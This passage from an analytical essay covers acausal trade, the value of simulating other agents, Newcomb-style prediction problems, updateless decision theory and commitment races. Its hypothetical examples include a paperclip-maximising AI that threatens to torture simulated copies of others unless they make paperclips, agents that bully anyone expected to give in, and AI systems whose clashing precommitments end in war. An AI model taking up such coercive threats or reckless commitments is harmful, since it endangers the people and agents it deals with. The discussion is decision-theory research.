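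This exploitation works because both papers assume that the simulator makes the best reply to whatever it learns. That rules out threats the simulator wouldn't want to carry out, and Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that this limits how widely their results apply. If Alice could commit to walking out on any robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time, Bob would submit a 95% robot. She would get 14 from trusting it, or 12 after paying for the simulation. Grounded FairBot has a similar commitment, because it copies the move it sees instead of making the best reply.

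### How many runs to buy

Alice can only choose whether to simulate, but A can also choose how many times to run its reconstruction of B. Kovařík and colleagues leave such repeated sampling to future work, though they mention related models in which players buy information of varying quality. In "oracle games", for example, a player who pays more has a better chance of learning the opponent's move.

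The following model is a made-up illustration, not a published result. Suppose A wants to estimate what proportion of civilisations like B are conditional cooperators, in order to decide how much music to make. Each run costs *c* and gives one yes-or-no answer, with variance σ². The variance of an average of *n* independent runs is σ²/*n*. Suppose also that A's theory is as informative as *m* runs, so that theory and runs together leave a variance of σ²/(*m* + *n*). Finally, suppose A loses *k* times this variance by making too much or too little music. A's total cost is

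*k*σ²/(*m* + *n*) + *cn*.

The next run saves about *k*σ²/(*m* + *n*)², and A should continue until this falls to *c*. The best number of runs is therefore

*n* = σ√(*k*/*c*) − *m*,

or zero if that is negative.

Let σ be 0.5, which is right if about half of these civilisations are conditional cooperators. Let *c* be 1 and *k* be 4,000,000, so that an error of one percentage point in A's estimate is as bad for A as having to run 400 simulations. A then wants information worth 1,000 runs in total, so it should run 800 simulations if its theory is worth 200 runs and none if its theory is worth 1,000. The table shows how the return falls when the theory is worth 200 runs.

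| Runs already made | Saving from the next run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 |
| 100 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 2.8 |
| 799 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 |

The reader's argument was missing a limit on *c*. In the model, the first run saves about *k*σ²/*m*², so A should simulate only if *c* is lower than that. With a theory worth 200 runs, the limit is 25. Critch's advice to rely on argument is correct when *c* is above the limit, and the reader's advice to mix methods is correct when *c* is below it.

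Both can be right at the same cost per run if theory also has a cost. Suppose a theory worth *m* runs costs *m*²/400, so each improvement costs more than the last. A should keep improving its theory until the next improvement costs as much as the run it replaces, which happens at *m* = 200. The theory then costs 100, and the remaining 800 runs cost 800. On average, theory supplies information at half the cost of simulation, as Critch would expect, but four fifths of the information comes from simulation. If each run cost more than about 2.9, A would do best to use theory alone.

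The number of runs worth doing grows only with the square root of the stakes. If errors did a hundred times as much damage, A would want ten times as much information. In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Davidson imagined each civilisation simulating a million others. For a million runs to be worthwhile in this model, even if A had no theory at all, an error of one percentage point would have to lose A as many resources as 400 million runs use. That could be the case if whole galaxies are at stake, but a run detailed enough to predict a civilisation would also use a lot of resources.

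In this model, A simulates more when each run needs fewer resources, unlike Alice in the trust game. If *c* falls to a quarter, the total information A wants doubles. The models differ because the proportion of conditional cooperators is fixed here, whereas Bobble adjusts its defection rate to the resources Alice needs for a simulation. If civilisations behave better when they expect others to simulate them, A's situation is partly like Alice's.

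Diminishing returns also depend on A choosing an amount, such as how much music to make. With a yes-or-no choice, returns can increase at first. Suppose A's theory carries as much weight as ten runs, seven of which found a conditional cooperator, and A will cooperate if its estimate is above one third. If eleven more runs all found defectors, the estimate would fall to 7/21, exactly one third, and A would still have no reason to change its mind. Up to eleven runs are therefore worth nothing to A, and only a batch of twelve or more can be worth running. An agent that stopped because the first run was useless might be stopping too early.

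### Errors that more theory won't remove

In the model, enough theory can replace any number of runs. This doesn't hold if theory has errors that more theory doesn't remove. A reviewer of *acausal normalcy* agreed with Critch that acausal trade would usually rely on abstract reasoning, and regarded literal simulation mainly as a convenient toy model. But the reviewer thought that human moral philosophy probably has biases specific to humans and to life on Earth. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, and humans would not know about the norm against them.

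Suppose A's theory has a typical error of five percentage points that further reasoning wouldn't reduce. A sample of 100 runs also has a typical error of five points, so the theory can't be worth more than 100 runs. If A had valued its theory at 1,000 runs and planned no simulations, it should now run about 900. This is probably the best argument for simulating at least a little, because civilisations that have only observed themselves are likely to have errors like this in their theories.

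The argument works only if the simulations don't share an error. A has to build its reconstruction of B from its own theory, so a false assumption about how minds evolve would affect every run. A shared error of five points would lose A 10,000, compared with the 1,900 it expected to lose to runs and sampling error combined. More runs wouldn't reduce this loss, and they would make A more confident in the wrong answer.

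Simulation can correct mistakes about what follows from A's assumptions, but not mistakes in the assumptions. If the hatred of spirals comes from an ordinary evolutionary process that A's simulation includes, A might discover it by watching, even though none of its theorists would have thought of it. If it comes from something A left out, neither simulation nor theory will find it. The reviewer suggested that acausal norms may depend on large-scale circumstances that humans don't yet know about, and A would have left those out.

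An advance in theory can also increase the number of simulations worth running, instead of replacing them. The reader who replied to Critch suggested combining reasoning with simulation to save computation. For example, if A could show that weather on B's planet has no effect on B's decision, it could leave the weather out of its simulations. If each run then took a quarter of the computation, A would want as much information as 2,000 runs provide, instead of 1,000.

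The model also assumes that A uses the results for only one decision. If A reuses the same runs for a hundred equally important decisions, the stakes are a hundred times as high and A wants information worth 10,000 runs. Even with a theory worth 1,000 runs, it should then run 9,000 simulations instead of none. A can also reuse a proof or a theory, so reuse doesn't always favour simulation. When A is still deciding how much to spend on simulations and how much on proofs or theories, reuse makes it worth spending more on both.

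A can use one set of runs in its dealings with any number of civilisations. Wei Dai's objection that there are too many civilisations to simulate is therefore less serious if A wants only an average. A thousand representative runs give a typical error of 1.6 percentage points whether the population is a million or 10^50. A could use such a sample to estimate what proportion of civilisations would return a favour. That is enough for A to decide how much music to make, but not to learn whether B would return the favour.

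## When predicting better makes an agent worse off

Being able to predict B can make A worse off if B acts differently because it expects A to predict it. The formula for the value of information leaves out this effect because it treats B's behaviour as fixed. When B's behaviour is fixed, a prediction that takes no resources can't make A worse off, because A could always ignore it.

### A player that can compute the prediction

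Suppose the player in Newcomb's problem has far more computing power than the predictor, and calculates the prediction before choosing. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the player takes both. The predictor can't simulate such a powerful player, but it can foresee this choice with a few lines of reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the player gets $1,000. A weaker player who took only the opaque box, because the predictor is usually right, would have got $1,000,000.

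This problem, which decision theorists call "agent simulates predictor", can arise without simulation. The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* quotes Gary Drescher's statement of the problem, credits an earlier formal model to Vladimir Slepnev, and works through two versions in which both sides use only proofs. One side reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true.

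In the first version, the player searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit, and the predictor searches PA proofs without limit. The player looks first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and acts on the first proof it finds. The player can't replay the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor will be right about one-boxing. If PA proves that the player takes one box, the player does, because what PA proves is true. Conversely, if the player takes one box, PA can prove it by tracing the player's finite search step by step. So the player proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and takes one box.

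The second version swaps the proof systems. The player searches PA without limit, and the predictor searches ZFC up to a length limit. Since the predictor's search is finite, the player can reproduce all of it in PA and so prove what is in the box. Whether the box is full or empty, the first proof the player finds leads it to take both boxes. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

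The successful player knows that the prediction will match its choice, while the unsuccessful one knows what the prediction is. Neither simulates anything in the ordinary sense, so abstract modelling causes the same harm as simulation once it reveals the predictor's answer.

A commenter on the post partly defended the unsuccessful player. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so as far as this player can tell, the predictor might be unreliable and taking both boxes might be right. The commenter still found it worrying that the player proves it would get nothing by taking one box, and finds no proof that it would get $1,000,000.

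### Choosing a policy before looking

Updateless decision theory avoids the loss by having the player choose a policy before it calculates anything. The predictor fills the box if the policy is "take one box whatever the calculation shows" and leaves it empty if the policy is "take both". The player should adopt the first policy and keep to it. It can then calculate the prediction safely, because the result won't change its choice.

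*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) applies the same reasoning to blackmail. A researcher who can predict an AI agent from its source code has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus only by paying the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent that sees the virus pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million or more. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. An agent that chooses between the policies "always pay" and "never pay" picks "never pay", so the researcher doesn't release it.

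A CDT agent could also bind itself never to pay, if the researcher hasn't yet copied its code. Once the researcher has the original code, the CDT agent thinks it can't influence the researcher's prediction, so it sees no point in binding itself. Civilisations without contact are always in this position, because nothing A does can affect B's model of A.

An updateless policy can require an agent to pass up a gain it knows it could get. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and wants Bob to think it is low. When she draws a low card, she would gain by showing it. But if she shows every low card, Bob will infer that any card she hides is high. To keep him from identifying her high cards, she has to hide her low cards too.

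The policy has to cover whatever the agent later meets. *Embedded Agency* objects that this makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. A real agent thinks of new possibilities as it goes along. For example, A could hardly decide how to treat every kind of civilisation before it had thought about any of them.

The meaning of "before" is also unclear when the information comes from calculation. The predictor's guess follows from its code, so a powerful player could have worked it out at any time. To choose well, the player must have thought enough to know that the predictor is accurate, but not so much that it knows the guess. It must also consider what the guess would have been if its policy had been different, even though the actual guess is a mathematical fact. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* offers no satisfactory account of how to reason about such alternatives.

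### Commitment races

Newcomb's predictor wants nothing from the player, but when two agents each want something from the other, each has a reason to fix its policy before it learns about the other. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that committing early in this way can lead to disaster. He describes agents that choose only by expected consequences as both bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats.

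The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. The payoffs below are made up, with driver A's listed first.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A drives straight | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each drives straight two times in 13 (about 15%) and gets 2.7 on average. Suppose instead that A can predict B perfectly, and B knows this. B drives straight, and A foresees this and swerves. A gets 1, less than the 2.7 it would average without the ability to predict B, even though the prediction was correct and took no resources.

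A could gain the advantage by committing to drive straight before learning anything about B. If B then finds out, B swerves and A gets 5. But B can do the same, and if each commits without knowing that the other has, both get −10.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the other agent when it fixes its policy, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the other on its own timeline, so two civilisations could race even if one died out a billion years before the other arose. Together they would gain by learning more before they commit, but each loses if it is the one that waits. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh that loss against the value of further thought, and still to commit much too early.

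Commitments can collide even when both agents mean well. In one of his examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. When the two systems meet years later, they end up at war.

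The disagreement can be tiny. In the earlier case of Alice and Bob, the Nash solution gives Alice 11.308 and Bob 3.843, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 11.304 and 3.845. If Alice insists on the first and Bob on the second, their demands are incompatible by a few thousandths of a unit. Each would lose far more than that if they made no deal, and presumably even more if they went to war.

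Kokotajlo made these strong claims tentatively and wasn't certain that the problem is a big one. His argument doesn't depend on simulation. A gives in because it has learned of B's commitment, and a proof or a sound guess about what civilisations like B do would have the same effect. Simulation may even be easier to avoid, because it takes a deliberate decision and a lot of hardware, while an argument can occur to someone who wasn't looking for it.

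### Remedies for the race

One remedy is for an agent to make its commitments before it predicts what others will do. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), imagines a flourishing civilisation that simulates histories in which things went wrong. In one of them it finds an AI that wants only paperclips and knows that others may be simulating it. The AI threatens to torture simulated copies of them unless they make paperclips. The civilisation should have committed to never giving in to such threats before it ran the simulation, since the AI would then have gained nothing by threatening it. The post argues that the civilisation had plenty of time to do this, because the main deadline is when an agent reads the other's commitment.

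Within days, the author had two doubts. The first was that an agent deciding which commitment to make might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be open to its threats. The second concerned agents so rigid that they resemble "rocks with ultimatums". A could add an exception to its policy and give in to any agent that became rigid without knowing about the exception. This can't encourage anyone to become rigid, because the exception excludes everyone who was counting on it, so A seems to gain by adding it. But if others reason the same way, an agent that commits early and in ignorance wins after all, and agents again have a reason to race to commit first.

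A commenter replied that A should refuse the rock too, because refusing punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. This works only if that decision depended on what agents like A would do. The author thought it might have, if even complex minds decide using simple rules that others can imagine.

The post's other remedy limits the damage when commitments clash. In its example, two agents each claim 51% of a pie without looking at the other's claim. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. They end up with 47% each. By the same rule, claims of 55% would leave each with 35%, and claims of 60% would leave each with 20%. If only one of them raised its claim from 51% to 60%, it would end up with 38% instead of 47%. Small misjudgements therefore lose the agents little. But the rule needs a divisible prize and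 two agents that both follow it, and it is hard to apply to a threat of torture, which isn't easily expressed as a share of a prize.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) doubts that such remedies are enough, although he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. A popular proposal is to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. This solves the problem if everyone does it, or if the other side adapts its demand to yours. But an agent following it deliberately doesn't adapt to the other side, and has no good reason to assume the other side will be more flexible.

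He also argues that updatelessness doesn't end the race. If two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are again playing Chicken without being able to see each other. With the payoffs above, if each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will drive straight, each expects 3.5 from driving straight and 2.8 from swerving, so both drive straight and crash. Agents with identical beliefs and methods might foresee this, but an agent that expects the other to yield has an incentive to make its own decision less dependent on the other's. Doing so would also weaken the correlations that ECL relies on.

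Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure for agents whose ideas of fairness differ. If the other side rejects an outcome of 100 for each, you offer one that gives you 98 and them 99, then one that gives you 96 and them 98. They make a similar series of offers, and you both reach a deal that wastes some value but is better than a fight. Neither side gains by being stubborn, because each concession gives the other side less than the original offer did.

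DiGiovanni objects that a bully might decline to take part in the procedure. If a paperclip-maximising AI is confident that a friendly AI will back down, it may refuse because removing the danger of war could encourage the friendly AI to demand more. The friendly AI could promise not to do this, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded if it had held different beliefs, which is hard to verify even for agents that can inspect each other.

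### Free simulation that hurts the simulator

The simulation games of Kovařík and colleagues show the same effect without threats. In their commitment game, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column, and player 1's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 plays left, which is better for it whatever player 1 does. Player 1's best response is down, so player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If player 1 can simulate player 2 for free and player 2 expects it to, player 2 knows that player 1 will answer left with down, which gives player 2 only 1, and right with up, which gives it 2. Player 2 therefore plays right, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 2.

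The original equilibrium still exists when simulating doesn't reduce player 1's payoff, because player 1 can choose not to simulate. But if there is any chance that player 2 will play right by mistake, player 1 does better by simulating than by playing down without simulating, and once player 1 simulates, player 2 prefers to play right. If player 1 were rewarded for simulating, the original equilibrium would disappear. A penalty for simulating doesn't remove the bad outcome. If simulating reduces player 1's payoff by 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 simulates half the time, otherwise plays up, and averages 0.9.

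Any accurate method of prediction would hurt player 1 in this way. Player 2 switches to right because it expects player 1 to know its move and make the best reply. If player 1 could predict player 2 in secret, player 2 would keep playing left and player 1 would still get 2.

This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games, whatever a simulation costs, the simulator gets at least as much in every equilibrium as it would without the option to simulate, and the simulated player gets no more. In their example, each player picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. Player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if the numbers match, and player 1 pays player 2 a dollar if they don't. With *N* = 10, player 1 loses 80 cents on average without simulation, but wins a dollar every time if it can simulate player 2 for free. Player 2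 can't benefit from being predictable, because player 1's best reply to any move is also the worst one for player 2. In the commitment game, player 1's best reply to right is very good for player 2. Civilisations that could trade have interests in common, so the zero-sum result doesn't apply to them.

Prediction can also hurt both players. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, player 1 proposes a joint business that would be worth 100 to each player. Player 2 would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. If player 1 guesses the password and steals the money, it gets 200 and player 2 gets −10. If it guesses wrong, it goes to jail and gets −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, player 1 doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. But if player 1 can easily simulate player 2, it can learn the password. Player 2 expects the theft and turns down the partnership,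 so neither gets the 100.

In this game, the method of prediction matters. An abstract model of player 2 might show that it is a reliable partner and will choose a password at random, which is all player 1 needs to know, without revealing the password. A perfect simulation that also reproduces player 2's random choice would reveal the password, which player 2 needs to keep secret. But if player 2 used its dog's name, someone who understood player 2 well could guess the password without running a simulation. The partnership is safe as long as player 1 can't predict the password by any method.

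### Ignorance that the other side believes in

The password game supports the view that coarse knowledge can be safer than detailed knowledge. A similar danger arises in the forests-and-music game. Suppose B's rule is to insist on the lopsided deal in which A always cooperates and B defects 60% of the time. If A learns this rule and makes the best reply, it accepts, because refusing would leave it 0.2 worse off. B gains from this rule only because it expects A to discover it and comply. If A knew only that civilisations like B tend to return favours, B would gain nothing from a tougher rule that A would never discover.

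But A's ignorance protects A only if B believes A is ignorant. Suppose that in Chicken, A has committed to driving straight without looking. B gets 1 by swerving, whether or not A has looked. If B drives straight, it gets 5 if A has looked, because A then swerves, and −10 if A hasn't. B should therefore drive straight if it thinks the probability that A has looked is above 11/15, or about 73%. If B drives straight because it wrongly thinks A has looked, A gets −10, when it could have got 1 by looking and then swerving.

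DiGiovanni considers it a big assumption that an agent can convince others it is updateless, even for AI systems that can interact. A can't send B any evidence, so B has to judge from its own model of A whether civilisations like A learn about the other agent before they commit. A civilisation known to have enormous computers is unlikely to have stayed ignorant. A's safety therefore depends on B predicting A well, even though A has chosen to know little about B.

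Coarse knowledge also has risks. A commenter on Chan (2025), *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, warned that a language model that assumes other models reason as it does, and therefore cooperates, may be exploited by models that don't. Similarly, if A knows too little about B to tell whether B is a conditional cooperator or a defector, A may make music and get nothing in return.

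A could instead settle its terms first and then learn as much as it likes. DupocBot does this with mutual cooperation as its terms, and uses its predictions only to check whether the opponent meets them. If B insists on defecting 60% of the time, DupocBot defects. It gives up the 0.2 it could have gained by complying, and B gets 1 instead of 4.2. A more powerful proof search helps DupocBot recognise more cooperators without making it easier to bully.

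In a symmetric game, mutual cooperation is an obvious choice of terms. But Alice and Bob have at least two reasonable standards to choose from. If each has settled on a different one, predicting each other perfectly only lets them know in advance that they won't reach a deal.
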